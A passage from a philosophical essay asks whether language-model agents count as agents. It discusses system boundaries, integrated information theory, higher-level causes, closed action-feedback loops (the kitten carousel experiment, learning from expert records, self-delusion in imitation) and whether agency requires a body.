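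This boundary also has problems. The agent's notes may be in the same folder as the program, and the harness may read both with the same command. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) separates memory from the environment by giving memory its own states and update rule. But the agent could also leave a comment in the program explaining the repair and rely on it a week later, which would make the comment both memory and environment. People outside the system can also change parts of it, as when a colleague edits the notes or the provider replaces the model. Whether such changes are tolerable depends on how common they are, and they may be very common for an agent whose notes anybody in an office can edit.

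Hardware has a more obvious boundary, but it is often in the wrong place. If everything runs on one laptop, the file and the model are both inside the boundary, so repairing the file is an internal change that needs no active states. If the model runs in a data centre, the same machines may be serving other users, and a session may move between machines.

A computer does fairly well on the tests. Influences reach it mainly through its ports and power supply, and its signals change things elsewhere. It also adapts to failed edits, but only while it is running the agent and not, for example, a payroll program. Milička adds that the hardware is interchangeable, and that in principle a person with pencil and paper could run the same model. The adaptation therefore seems to belong to the software's organization rather than to the hardware.

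### The user as part of the system

*Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) models a user and a computer as two agents that form each other's environment. Each has its own Markov blanket, which can move. A tool extends what its user can sense and do. Handing a task over to software "pulls in" the user's blanket, because the user stops controlling some actions and attending to some observations. In the file-editing example, the user stands between the model and the file when approving every edit, but not when absent. Murray-Smith and colleagues suggest that statistical measures could detect such shifts from records of an interaction, though the records alone might not show the direction of influence.

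A single boundary around the user and machine easily passes the tests. Influences enter through the user's senses and the network, the repaired program affects the people who use it, and the user will eventually notice if edits stop working. But a person with a hammer would also pass, because anything that contains an agent is likely to adapt when the agent does. Passing therefore does not show that the pair is itself an agent. Showing that would require an adaptation that depends on both parts, such as a way of repairing programs that neither the user nor the machine would have reached alone.

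### Simulating a boundary and having one

Most of these boundaries exist in software, and a sceptic could say the chips contain only voltages. Two arguments from research on consciousness suggest that the borders of a program are not borders of the physical system that runs it. Neither argument is directly about agency, so applying them to agency takes a further step.

Wiese and Friston (2021) used the free energy principle to distinguish being a conscious system from simulating one, and Wiese, a philosopher, has since developed the argument. He grants that a computer simulating an organism and its surroundings might perform the same computations as the organism. But a standard computer keeps its memory apart from its processor. To update the simulated inside of a cell, the processor fetches the numbers that represent the membrane and the interior, calculates a new value for the interior,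 and writes it back. The number for the membrane therefore affects the number for the interior only through the processor, whereas a real membrane acts directly on what it encloses.

Wiese calls the missing feature *causal flow*, which requires that the causal connections between the physical parts match those in the computation. He finds three other differences between organisms and computers. An organism's body constrains its computations much more tightly than a computer's hardware does, its computations use less energy, and they help keep it in existence. He doubts that consciousness requires the first two and thinks the third may be too strong a requirement, but he considers causal flow a plausible one.

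Wiese supports this by asking what one could detach. In principle, surgeons could move a brain from a vat into a body without changing its internal structure. But nobody could unplug the part of a computer that simulates a brain from the part that simulates the brain's world, because the same processor and memory serve both. One could copy the simulated brain's software to a robot, but the original hardware would stay behind. Wiese admits he has no decisive answer to someone who thinks moving the software is enough.

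The argument applies less well to a language agent than to a simulated organism. The file in the example is an actual file, not a simulated one. If the model runs in a data centre and the file is on the user's laptop, someone can disconnect the laptop and connect another, so the agent's outer boundary has a physical counterpart. Inside the data centre, influences still pass through processors, but influences in a cell also pass through intermediate molecules, so whether a connection counts as direct depends partly on how finely one describes it.

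A shared processor is an extreme case, since disabling it would cut every connection at once. That might matter for consciousness, but it is harder to see why it would matter for agency, because it does not affect whether the file gets repaired or how the agent responds when a repair fails.

### Borders in the hardware

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory, which starts from features that every experience is assumed to have and derives from them what the physical basis of experience must be like. One of these features is that experience has definite borders. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) give the example of vision, which takes in the whole visual field but does not extend behind one's head. They infer that the physical basis must also be one definite set of units, "neither less nor more".

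Integrated information theory picks out the set of elements whose causal power over itself is hardest to reduce to that of its separate parts, as measured by a quantity written Φ. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out that the theory therefore supplies both a rule for dividing up the world and a measure to apply to the pieces. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the result depends on the physical connections, regardless of which program runs on them, and even inactive elements affect it.

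Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, compared small networks of logic gates with a basic computer that simulated them. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), a paper on free will by supporters of integrated information theory, describes a 117-gate computer that reproduces everything a four-gate network does. The four gates form a single irreducible system, but the computer as a whole has zero integrated information and splits into small pieces, such as its clock and its memory registers. These pieces are the same whichever network the computer simulates. If integrated information theory is right, no physical border in the computer corresponds to the edge of the simulated network. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate our behaviour without having our experience.

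That conclusion is about experience. *Only what exists can cause* extends it to causation:

1. Only something that exists for itself, which in this theory means something conscious, can properly cause anything.
2. The computer as a whole does not exist for itself.
3. So the computer as a whole causes nothing.

The paper contrasts a person who raises a hand to ask a question with a person in deep sleep whose hand rises after a burst of activity in the spinal cord. Only the first movement begins in a conscious entity, which the paper calls an autonomous agent. This is a good example of the difference between acting and having something happen to one's body. But the sleeper also lacks any reason for the movement, so the example does not show that consciousness makes the difference.

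Findlay and colleagues also use "cause" in a special sense. They say that a rock that rolls into an empty car isn't a cause in the full sense, because neither object is conscious, but that it is still meaningful to call the rock the cause. The three tests require only this ordinary sense. Someone could accept all their findings about experience and still hold that a language agent's boundary makes a causal difference. To deny that the language agent *acts*, they would need a separate premise that only conscious things act, and most of the definitions of agency discussed earlier don't include one.

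Φ can also differ between systems that behave identically. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) constructs two circuits that operate an electronic tollbooth's barrier in the same way and whose internal states match one to one. Only one circuit contains feedback, and its Φ is above zero, while the other's is zero. This makes it awkward to use Φ to decide which systems act, though supporters of the theory can reply that Φ was designed to measure something else.

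### Causes at a higher level

A more direct defence of software boundaries starts from the idea that causes are things one can manipulate to change their effects. If someone replaces the agent's error message with "file not found", the model will probably output a different edit. Storing the original message on a different chip would leave the edit the same. On this view the error message is a cause of the edit, even though it consists of voltages. Citing the message is arguably more informative than citing the exact voltages, which could have differed in many ways without changing the edit.

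The standard objection to higher-level causes is that the physical state of the parts at one moment already determines what happens next, so higher-level causes add nothing. *Only what exists can cause* describes this objection and rejects it. The paper accepts that causes at one level exclude causes at another, but argues that a conscious decision excludes the neurons as causes. Defenders of higher-level causes can answer that the message and its voltages are not separate influences competing to produce one edit. Changing the message changes some of the voltages, and the edit still depends on the message.

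This answer complicates the tests. Although an experimenter can heat a room while holding a thermostat's sensor fixed, nobody can change a message without changing some of the voltages that make it up. The tests therefore need a rule for when a change to many small parts counts as one intervention on a larger state.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) proposes conditions that could serve as such a rule. They distinguish groupings of physical states that belong to the system itself from those that an observer has merely imposed. Among other things, the groups must respond to interventions in a regular way and be *dynamically closed*, meaning that the current group, the input and any intervention together determine the next group, regardless of which physical state within the current group the system is in.

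Their example is a small machine with an input u and two internal variables, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. The machine's output is x, and at each step

next x = y
next y = x ⊕ u

where ⊕ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. If x and y start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0 and 0, the outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0. If someone forces y to 0 after the first step, the outputs become 0, 0, 0, 0. A computer that stores x and y in two memory registers will respond to the same intervention in the same way. A lookup table that lists the right output for every sequence of inputs also gives 0, 0, 1, 0, but it has no y to change. An observer could label one of its entries "y", but changing that entry would not have the effects that changing y has in the original machine.

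The tokens in a language agent's context meet this standard well, because the model's next pass depends on which tokens they are, not on which chips hold them. The meaning of an error message meets it less well, because two messages with the same meaning may consist of different tokens and lead to different edits.

Kanai and Ma also argue that integrated information theory itself relies on a choice made from outside the system when it takes hardware elements as the units. The system's own units might instead be combinations of those elements, and it might have relevant organization at more than one level. They acknowledge that the verdict on simulations could change if the theory is right that a system has a single definite border. Their positive claim also assumes that consciousness depends on causal organization. The claim that a program's states can be causes doesn't need that assumption,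 so it is easier to apply to agency.

Higher-level causation doesn't tell us which boundary is the agent's, however, because several of the five boundaries contain higher-level states that make a difference. Kanai and Ma leave open how to select the right level, and a pocket calculator isn't an agent even though its registers respond to interventions. In the file-editing example, the adaptation test gives a reason to prefer the model with its tools and memory. But the engineer who configures the harness decides whether the notes folder belongs to the agent, and can reverse that decision by changing a setting.

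## Acting and receiving the results: the closed loop

When a tester secretly redirected the repair agent's edits, the agent could adapt only because the same error message kept coming back. An agent that receives the results of its actions is in a *closed loop*, where its outputs change its later inputs, and those inputs change its later outputs.

A closed loop can't be enough for agency, since a rock and the air around it form one by exchanging heat. It is harder to say whether one is necessary, partly because a system might need a loop while it learns, while it acts, or both. An archer who shoots an arrow and dies before it lands has surely acted, but the archer learned to shoot by watching many earlier arrows land.

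### The argument from control

An influential argument that learning requires a loop comes from Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, in *Generating meaning* (2024), whose co-authors include Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark. They start from a similarity. Brains and generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, both seem to work by means of generative models. The argument then goes roughly like this:

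1. To stay alive, an organism has to control its exchanges with its surroundings.
2. To control them, it needs a model of how its own actions will change what it senses.
3. Whenever it acts, it puts that model to the test.
4. Genuine understanding depends on such tests.
5. Generative AI systems learn passively from data, so their models don't have to capture or control the results of action.
6. So passive learning does not give these systems genuine understanding.

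This conclusion about understanding also matters for agency, because a system that doesn't understand what its outputs lead to can hardly produce them for the sake of their results.

Premise 2 is plausible because a forecaster on shore only needs to predict the weather, while the boat's program must also predict that steering for the harbour will change its sensor reading. The storm example supports premise 3, since the direction of influence was revealed by interventions rather than readings.

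Premise 4 is the doubtful one, because it could mean either that a system must carry out the tests itself or only that it must have the results of somebody's tests. A chemistry student who reads about an explosion learns something about what causes explosions without setting one off.

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) restate the case more cautiously in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*. They call training "passive" if someone other than the learner selects the data. By this standard, today's robots are largely passive learners too, because developers often build their software on language models and leave most of the interaction until late in training. Children start with interaction, handling and probably dropping cups before they learn the word "fragile". Animals also choose much of their own data by exploring where they expect to learn something.

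But Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues also describe animals whose models don't come entirely from their own actions. The brain circuits that rodents use for navigation are largely in place before the animal explores, and movement then aligns them with the world. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons, neural activity runs through patterns that correspond to moving forward, reversing and turning even when researchers hold the worm still. Much of the testing of these patterns presumably happened through natural selection on the worm's ancestors. If that testing can count towards an animal's understanding, it is harder to insist that every learner must test its model through its own actions.

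Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether passive training will run into fundamental limits. They add that active and passive learning might arrive at similar representations of some domains, such as space. The disagreement is therefore largely empirical.

### The active and the passive kitten

In the classic experiment on this question, published in 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein studied ten pairs of kittens, most of them raised in darkness. For about three hours a day, they put each pair in a lit carousel, where one kitten walked around and its movements pulled the other along in a small gondola. Both kittens saw much the same moving scene, but only the walking kitten controlled it.

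Held and Hein then placed each kitten on a narrow bridge over a sheet of glass, with a shallow drop visible on one side and a deep drop on the other. The active kittens stepped down on the shallow side in all twelve of their trials. The passive kittens stepped down on that side only about half the time, as if they couldn't tell the difference. They also failed to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface. They recovered within days once they could walk freely in the light.

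The design is good because the kittens in each pair received nearly the same images, so a lack of visual experience can't explain the difference between them. A passive kitten may have paid less attention, though, since nothing it did changed the view. The tests also measured a specific skill, using sight to guide movement, and probably didn't measure understanding in general.

The experiment has another limit, which matters more for artificial systems. The passive kitten saw the moving scene but had no access to the other kitten's muscle commands, so it could not learn which steps produced which changes in the view. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a kitten needs to act or only needs to know which action came before each result. A program that learns from a recording of both actions and results has the information the passive kitten lacked, but it doesn't perform the actions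 itself as the active kitten did.

### Learning to experiment from a record

Pearl argued that a machine-learning system that only fits observed data can't learn more than associations, whatever quantity it optimises. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, showed that this conclusion is too strong when the data contain someone else's experiments. As an analogy, they asked whether a person could learn to do new experiments by reading a textbook about past ones.

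Their simplest task has five variables, A to E. Each episode has a new network of influences among the variables, with new strengths and noise levels. The learner first gets five steps to experiment. At each step it sets one variable to 4 or −4 and observes the others. It must then make a particular variable, say E, as large as possible.

During training the learner only learned to predict the actions of an expert program, and never took an action that had any effect. The program set each variable in turn, worked out the network from the results, and then chose the best intervention. The training episodes covered 1,277 possible networks, and D did not affect E in any of them, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then tested the learner on networks in which D was the strongest influence on E, or lay on the path from the strongest influence to E. A learner that had only memorised which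 variables tend to matter would not have chosen to intervene on D.

The learner instead earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating the experiment that had produced the highest value or relying on correlations.

Further experiments showed what this result depended on:

- *Variety in training.* With 428 training networks instead of 1,277, the learner did less well on new networks. With 195, it did poorly.
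- *Acting when tested.* In one variant, the learner could only watch the variables change by themselves before it had to choose. It did much worse, even on the kinds of network it had trained on.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They described a game with three identical objects, in which only one feature (colour, shape or texture) mattered and the model was not told which. The model could change a feature of one object and find out whether choosing that object earned a reward. After three such experiments, it had to choose from three new objects, each the odd one out in a different way.

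The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could still solve games in which the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. It also had a good deal of help, because it chose from a short menu at each point and Lampinen and colleagues had picked the best of ten candidate prompts for each condition, judging them on games about the two familiar features.

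These worlds are small and simple, and Lampinen and colleagues cite evidence that people, animals and programs often learn more efficiently by acting than by observing passively. But their results count against the strong reading of premise 4, because a system can learn how to test its beliefs without ever having run a test. A report of an experiment still tells the reader what happened when someone intervened, and the internet has many such reports, including people's accounts of how they fixed their programs.

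The learner is also a difficult case for Butlin, who holds that a program that merely copied another's moves would not be an agent. The learner was trained entirely by copying, yet when setting D has an effect that it never had in training, the learner discovers this and changes what it does, which meets the adaptation test. Butlin could reply that the learner inherited its strategy from an expert that was sensitive to results. That may be true, but it does not explain why an equally flexible strategy should count for less because it was inherited.

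### Why a system's own output is not evidence

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use two boxes to explain a problem with learning from an expert. One box contains a prize and the other a frog. Their expert always picks correctly, but they note that the problem is the same when the expert sometimes makes mistakes.

Suppose the prize is equally likely to be in either box, and an expert who can see it picks the right box 90% of the time. A model learns from records of the expert's picks and what was in the boxes. To anyone watching the expert, a pick is good evidence:

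P(prize in 1 | expert picks 1) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Now the model has to pick a box without seeing the prize. In the records, experts chose each box half the time, so the model picks one at random, say box 1. If it treats this pick like an expert's, it will assign a probability of 0.9 to the prize being in box 1. It would have assigned the same probability to box 2 if it had picked that instead.

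The expert's pick was informative because the prize's location influenced it. Nothing of the kind influenced the model's pick. The model has intervened, like somebody who pushes a barometer's needle, and so it should leave out the factors of 0.9 and 0.1:

P(prize in 1 | do(model picks 1)) = 0.5

The model can still learn from what it finds when it opens the box. Ortega and colleagues say that one can't learn from one's own actions, only from their effects.

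The mistake can substantially reduce the model's return. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the model can pay 20 to look inside both boxes before opening one. A model that assigns box 1 a probability of 0.9 estimates a return of 90 from opening it at once and 80 from looking first, so it doesn't look. Its actual average return is 50. A model that keeps the probability at 0.5 looks first and gets 80.

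Results don't always correct the error either. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows the best machine, plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. Its confidence that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If it also counts its own choice as an expert's, the same loss *raises* its confidence to 33%:

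(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33

In one simulated run, a model that reasoned this way played machine 3 nineteen times out of twenty and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best. In a second run it mostly played machine 2, and in a third it found machine 1. The models that treated their choices as interventions tried more machines early on and were mostly playing machine 1 by the end of all three of their runs. Three runs of each kind don't prove much, but the calculation shows why the first model got stuck.

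A language model learns from text whose writers knew things the model cannot see. Suppose a model repairing code writes "the fault is in line 12" before it has opened the file. People who write such things have usually looked, so in the training data the sentence is good evidence that line 12 is faulty. When the model produces the sentence as a guess, it is not evidence, but the model may continue as if someone had checked.

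*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment that bears on this indirectly. The experiment interrupted a model at 240 points while it was reasoning about which move to make on a grid, and added a sentence stating that, on a second look at the grid, the correct move was the one the model currently ranked second. In the 201 cases analysed, the model always switched to this move if it had previously given its eventual action a probability below 0.7. When that probability was 0.95 or more, it still switched 62.5% of the time. Comparisons with other added sentences indicated that the content mattered, not just the extra text.

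The added sentence contained no new information about the grid, so a system that kept track of what it had checked would have had little reason to change its answer. But models sometimes catch real mistakes by going over a problem again, so giving such a sentence some weight is reasonable. The researchers wrote the sentence themselves, so the result doesn't show how often a model's *own* unfounded sentences mislead it.

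Animals handle this problem by sending a copy of the brain's commands to the muscles to the senses as well, which can then discount the expected effects. Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this is why people can't tickle themselves. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues describe such mechanisms as a way of setting the boundary between self and world. A harness's labels showing who wrote each piece of text could serve a similar purpose, but only if the model has learned to treat its own text differently from other text.

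However, a language agent shouldn't ignore everything it wrote. Suppose it opened the file yesterday, found the fault in line 12 and saved a note. Today the file's contents are no longer in the context, and the note is the best evidence it has. Whether an output counts as evidence depends on what the system had access to when producing it, which may not be clear from the text alone.

Ortega and colleagues proposed a training method that avoids the error. The model chooses, the expert then reveals what they would have chosen, and training raises the probability of the expert's choice. The episode continues from the model's choice, not the expert's, so the model learns what follows from its own choices. The drawback is that an expert has to be available throughout. Ortega and colleagues argued that fixed records aren't enough in general, because the expert may have known something that the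 records leave out.

This is consistent with Lampinen and colleagues' success with fixed records. Their expert experimented on every variable in an order that didn't depend on the network, and the record included all the results, so the expert's choices revealed nothing that was hidden from the learner. In the box example, a model could likewise safely copy an expert who can't see the prize, opens a box at random, and switches if there is a frog in it. The danger comes from copying people who know more than the model does, and such people wrote a great deal of the text on the internet. The danger is smaller when the model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew, as when the whole faulty program is in the context.

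### How far language agents have closed the loop

In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov responded to a paper by Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues that had not yet appeared in print. They argued that language models differ from living things only in degree. In their view, language models already fit active inference, except that they lack a tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the results.

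Some researchers compare training to perception, because in both a system improves its model by reducing prediction errors. A language model's outputs are its active states. They change the world when people publish them, carry out plans the model suggested, connect the model to other software, or change their minds after a conversation. Some of these changes end up in text on the internet, which then enters the training data of later models. But developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and little of what a model had done reached that data.

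Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways to close the gap, from loosest to tightest:

- A model's published outputs become part of the next model's training data.
- Developers use conversations with a model to adjust later versions of it.
- The model keeps learning while in use, with its outputs and users' responses as a continuous training signal.

They also considered what they called minimal versions of the loop, such as web search and training on people's ratings. They did not think these closed the gap, because what the model did in use still did not affect its later training.

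This is an odd standard. In the boat example, the program perceived by revising its belief about whether there was a storm, while its model of storms and sensors stayed the same. The closest equivalent in a language agent is a new error message in the context, which changes what the model does next without changing its parameters. Training is more like the slower process of learning what storms are like. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs*, a forum post that takes a similar view to Kulveit and colleagues', observes that theories of the predictive brain usually assume a continuous loop of learning, prediction and action, with no division between training and use. Language models do have that division, so they can close the loop in one phase without closing it in the other.

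By 2026, tool use had closed the loop during a task, as the repair agent's successive edits show. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), includes the loop in its definition of an agent as something that acts, observes the effects, and uses this feedback to adapt its policy. It also describes a shift in the field from concentrating on training towards learning while the model is in use.

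Reinforcement learning on agents' own runs has partly closed the loop between acting and receiving the results. It also helps with the problem of the boxes, because a model that picks blindly and then acts as if it were 90% sure will do badly, and training will tend to correct it. However, this stage usually follows long training to predict text that the model had no part in choosing, and it often takes place in environments developers built for the purpose.

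| Loop | What the outputs change | What the results change | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| During a task | Files, web pages, a user's replies | The context, and so the next output | Closed in language agents; in a chat, the user closes it |
| From one task to the next | Saved notes | Later contexts | Closed if the harness keeps notes |
| Training on the agent's own runs | A training environment | The model's parameters | Closed during that stage, after much passive training |
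| From everyday use back into training | The world, including text on the internet | A later model's parameters | Loose and slow |
| Continuous learning in use | The world | The model's own parameters | Still largely a research problem |

Kulveit and colleagues also made the bolder prediction that closing the loop would by itself make language models more like agents, because a system that minimises prediction error would learn to change the world to match its predictions. For example, a model that predicted a certain kind of text might learn to act in ways that make such text more common.

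This doesn't follow from the loop alone. Suppose a model's outputs spread across the internet, and its developers then train a successor to predict the resulting text. The training procedure adjusts the successor to fit that text but doesn't reward the earlier outputs for having made it easier to predict, so it doesn't teach any model to produce outputs with that effect. For such a drive to develop, the procedure would have to favour outputs because of what they led to, which is Butlin's condition again. Reinforcement learning does this, but developers seldom reward predictability. Active inference programs do act to make their predictions come true, but only because their designers built them to choose actions that way.

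An agent probably doesn't need the last two loops in the table either. A person who could no longer form lasting memories could still cook a meal, taste it and add salt. Barandiaran and Almendros's comparison of a language model to the hero of *Memento* weakens their case, because he spends the film acting on his notes. Lasting change matters a good deal for how much a system can learn, and perhaps for whether it is the same agent from one year to the next. But the repair agent's second edit depends on the result of its first, even if its parameters never change.

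A chatbot without tools is a weaker case, because it finds out what its advice led to only if the user reports back. If someone asks for a recipe and never returns, the loop stays open, as it did for the archer. Robots get feedback from every movement, but most of what their models learned came from data that others had selected, as Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues point out. Game-playing programs like MuZero have the tightest loops. MuZero learned from the results of a huge number of its own moves, and each move in a match changes the position it faces next. It has no body and can act only on a board, but if agency required only a closed loop, it would have a better claim to agency than any language agent.

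## What a body adds

MuZero learned from the results of its own moves, but it acts only within board games and video games. People who doubt that it is an agent may feel that it needs a body to be one. But "embodiment" has several meanings, and a system can be embodied in one sense but not in others.

### Four senses of embodiment

- *Coupling to an environment.* The system is in a closed loop with its surroundings. *From cacophony to hierarchy* uses a stricter version, in which the link has to be continuous and run through sensory and motor channels.
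- *A physical body with sensors and motors.* The system senses and moves things in physical space.
- *A simulated body.* The system has a position, a field of view and perhaps limbs, all of them data in a virtual world.
- *A living body.* The body produces and maintains its own parts. *From cacophony to hierarchy* suggests that a machine might have to be something like an artificial organism to have one.

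| System | Coupled | Physical body with sensors and motors | Simulated body | Living body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Only by exchanging heat and the like | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Barely: one sensor and one switch | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chatbot | Only through the person typing | No | No | No |
| Language agent | Yes, one command at a time | No | Only if it controls a character, as Voyager does | No |
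| Game-playing agent | Yes | No | Adaptive Agent has one; MuZero playing Go does not | No |
| Robot | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A physical body has to be more than matter, since a chatbot runs on cables, chips and circuit boards that nobody would call its body. Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, distinguishes three grades. A thinking thing *is* a body if it is a connected piece of matter. It *has* a body if it can also sense the world outside it, through sense organs that make a difference to it. It is *embodied* if it can also directly control the movement of some objects in that world.

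Miller then drops the requirement that the parts be connected. A smart-home device that turns lamps on and off in other rooms could count as embodied if it could think and sense, even though the device itself has no moving parts. A thermostat can also sense and control things, and it is excluded only because her definition covers only things that think.

### The argument for a body

The usual argument for requiring a body goes like this:

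1. An agent must be able to tell the effects of its own outputs from other changes.
2. Only a body supplies the regularities that make this possible.
3. So an agent needs a body.

A person who turns their eyes shows what premise 1 is about. If the eyes turn 10° to the left, everything in view should shift 10° to the right. If a cup shifts 13°, then the cup has moved as well:

change in the world = observed change − change predicted from one's own movement

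The brain makes this subtraction possible by sending copies of motor commands to the senses. In their paper on grounded world models, Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that these copies may also contribute to the sense of being in control, and that disruptions to this mechanism may cause some disorders in which people fail to recognise their own part in an outcome.

It is less clear that agency requires the ability to distinguish the changes one causes from other changes. Someone may cause an outcome by acting without recognising that they caused it. A bacterium can detect that sugar is increasing, but probably not whether it swam towards the sugar or the sugar drifted towards it. Premise 1 would then exclude the bacterium, which is the enactivists' model agent. That would be a problem for anyone who wants to combine this argument with theirs. But the premise is plausible for an agent that learns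 from its actions, because such an agent will learn the wrong lesson if it thinks it caused changes that would have happened anyway.

For premise 2, *Fusing autonomy and sociality via embodied emergence and development of behaviour* gives the example of swinging an arm. The arm can follow endlessly many paths, but the distances between its joints constrain all of them. Suppose that an upper arm is 30 cm long, that the distance from elbow to hand is 25 cm, and that the elbow is bent by an angle θ from straight. The distance d from shoulder to hand is then

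d² = 30² + 25² + 2 × 30 × 25 × cos θ

A person's hand is 55 cm from the shoulder when the arm is straight and about 39 cm away when the elbow is at a right angle. It can never be more than 55 cm away, so a hand that the person sees 70 cm from the shoulder belongs to somebody else. This limit applies to every movement, including ones the person has never made before, which makes it useful in new situations.

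In *Perception as self-organizing interaction*, Leisman, Roy and Alfasi (2026) argue more strongly that perception depends on lawful relations between movement, the limits of the body and feedback from the surroundings, and that robust perception is impossible without embodied interaction. They cite studies in which restricting infants' movement delayed or changed their depth perception. But they also cite experiments with tools and virtual environments in which changing how sensations depended on actions changed what people perceived. Those experiments suggest that the relation between action and sensation matters more than whether a biological body produces it.

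### Stable tools instead of a body

A language agent with stable tools is a good test of premise 2. Suppose the repair agent edits line 12 of a file and then reads the file back. Its tools are regular enough for it to predict that line 12 will contain the new text and every other line will be unchanged. If line 30 has changed too, the agent has good evidence that somebody else is working on the file. The agent is doing the same subtraction as with the cup, without a body in the ordinary sense.

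The regularities also hold for files the agent has never opened, just as the length of an arm limits movements its owner has never made. In some ways they are more reliable than a body's, because a file normally keeps exactly what the agent wrote to it, whereas a thrown ball rarely lands in the same place twice.

A defender of the premise could reply that bodies are more constant than an agent's tools. People use the same hands for every task, but an engineer can rename an agent's tools overnight. Miller describes a program that had learned to play the video game Breakout, in which a player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at targets. When somebody moved the paddle further up the screen, the program had trouble adapting, while people adjusted quickly. She compares the change to having to control one's hand from a metre away. The human players still moved their hands and eyes in much the same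 way as before.

This is some evidence that a constant set of things to control helps an agent transfer a skill. However, the human players also had years of experience with other games and with moving objects in general, as Miller notes, so constancy may explain only part of the difference. Bodies also change. In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) point out that animals learn models of their bodies as they grow, whereas most robot learning assumes a fixed, adult-like body. An agent therefore needs controls that change slowly enough for it to keep up, and tools can provide them.

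Another reply is that the tools *are* the agent's body. Miller's view allows this, since she doesn't require the parts of a body to be connected, and she cites the philosopher David Armstrong's suggestion that a body is whatever an agent controls directly. This reply makes premise 2 true but leaves the conclusion almost empty, because if any reliable set of controls counts as a body, "an agent needs a body" means only that an agent needs some reliable way of affecting things. Anyone who denies that software can be an agent because it has no body must be using "body" in its ordinary sense, and in that sense premise 2 is false.

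A body gives continuous feedback, which tools usually don't. A walking person feels every step, but the repair agent learns nothing about the file between one command and the next. A colleague could change line 30 and change it back without the agent finding out. These gaps limit what an agent can know and how quickly it can respond, but people can still play chess by post while waiting days for each move.

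### A person who cannot move

People with *locked-in syndrome* are almost completely paralysed but can think and usually see and hear. Many communicate by moving their eyes. A person who writes to a friend this way is clearly exercising agency, so if agency requires bodily movement, it requires very little.

Miller says that a person whose whole body is paralysed, including the eyes, has a body but is no longer embodied, because they can perceive the world but not affect it. If a device then uses the person's brain signals to move a machine, Miller counts the person as embodied again, even though no muscle has moved. She takes this case from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who uses it as an example of action without bodily movement.

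Without the device, it is harder to say whether the person is still an agent. They might decide to go through a poem from memory, lose their place and start again, which sounds like something they do rather than something that happens to them. Miller sets such mental actions aside. She holds that a full agent must be able to act on an external world, because otherwise it can't compare what it expected with what happened. She argues that expecting the result in mental arithmetic is the same as working it out, so there is nothing to check the expectation against.

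That argument seems wrong about arithmetic. Somebody multiplying 17 by 24 in their head can estimate about 400, then forget to carry and get 308. They can tell from the gap that something went wrong, and a second attempt gives 408. The estimate and the result come from different processes in the same mind, and one can correct the other. The paralysed person can therefore do something, find that it has failed and try again without affecting anything outside their head.

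Philosophers have also imagined thinkers without senses. The medieval philosopher Avicenna described an adult who comes into existence floating in space, unable to see or hear, with no part of the body touching another. According to Miller, the philosopher David Chalmers's 2023 paper *Does thought require sensory grounding?* uses this case as an example of a "pure thinker", a being that thinks without sensing anything. Miller objects that the floating person's senses still work but have nothing to detect. She substitutes a "senseless thinker", born without any senses, including the sense of their own limbs, who she believes could never form expectations or intentions.

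If pure thinkers are possible, the lack of a camera is a poor reason to deny that a language model thinks. Showing that a pure thinker *acts* would take more. Miller questions how a thinker without senses could ever have begun to act, since it has never learned what effects anything has. This doubt doesn't apply to the paralysed person, who spent years learning this before the paralysis. A human being may therefore need a body to become an agent but not to remain one.

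The paralysed person still has a heartbeat and a metabolism, so the case counts against the claim that agency requires a body that moves, but not the claim that it requires a living body. People who make the second claim usually do so because a living body can die. That argument is separate from the one about distinguishing the changes one causes from other changes.

### A model of a body, or a sense of one

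If the regularities matter more than a physical body, a system might only need to have learned them. Butlin, Long and others took roughly this approach in 2023, in a list of properties that would make an AI system a better candidate for consciousness. In van Duijn and colleagues' summary of their view, the key feature of embodiment is a model of how the system's outputs affect its inputs, not a physical body. This model helps the system distinguish changes it caused from changes in the world. Butlin, Long and others judged systems that control robots or virtual characters to be weak or uncertain candidates for the full form of embodiment found in animals.

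The list contains indicators of consciousness, which *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) presents as a guide to how confident one should be that a system is conscious. Embodiment and agency have separate entries, and the agency entry covers learning from feedback and selecting outputs in the light of goals. Butlin, Long and others therefore don't make embodiment a condition for agency, though their version of embodiment is a natural candidate for anyone who does.

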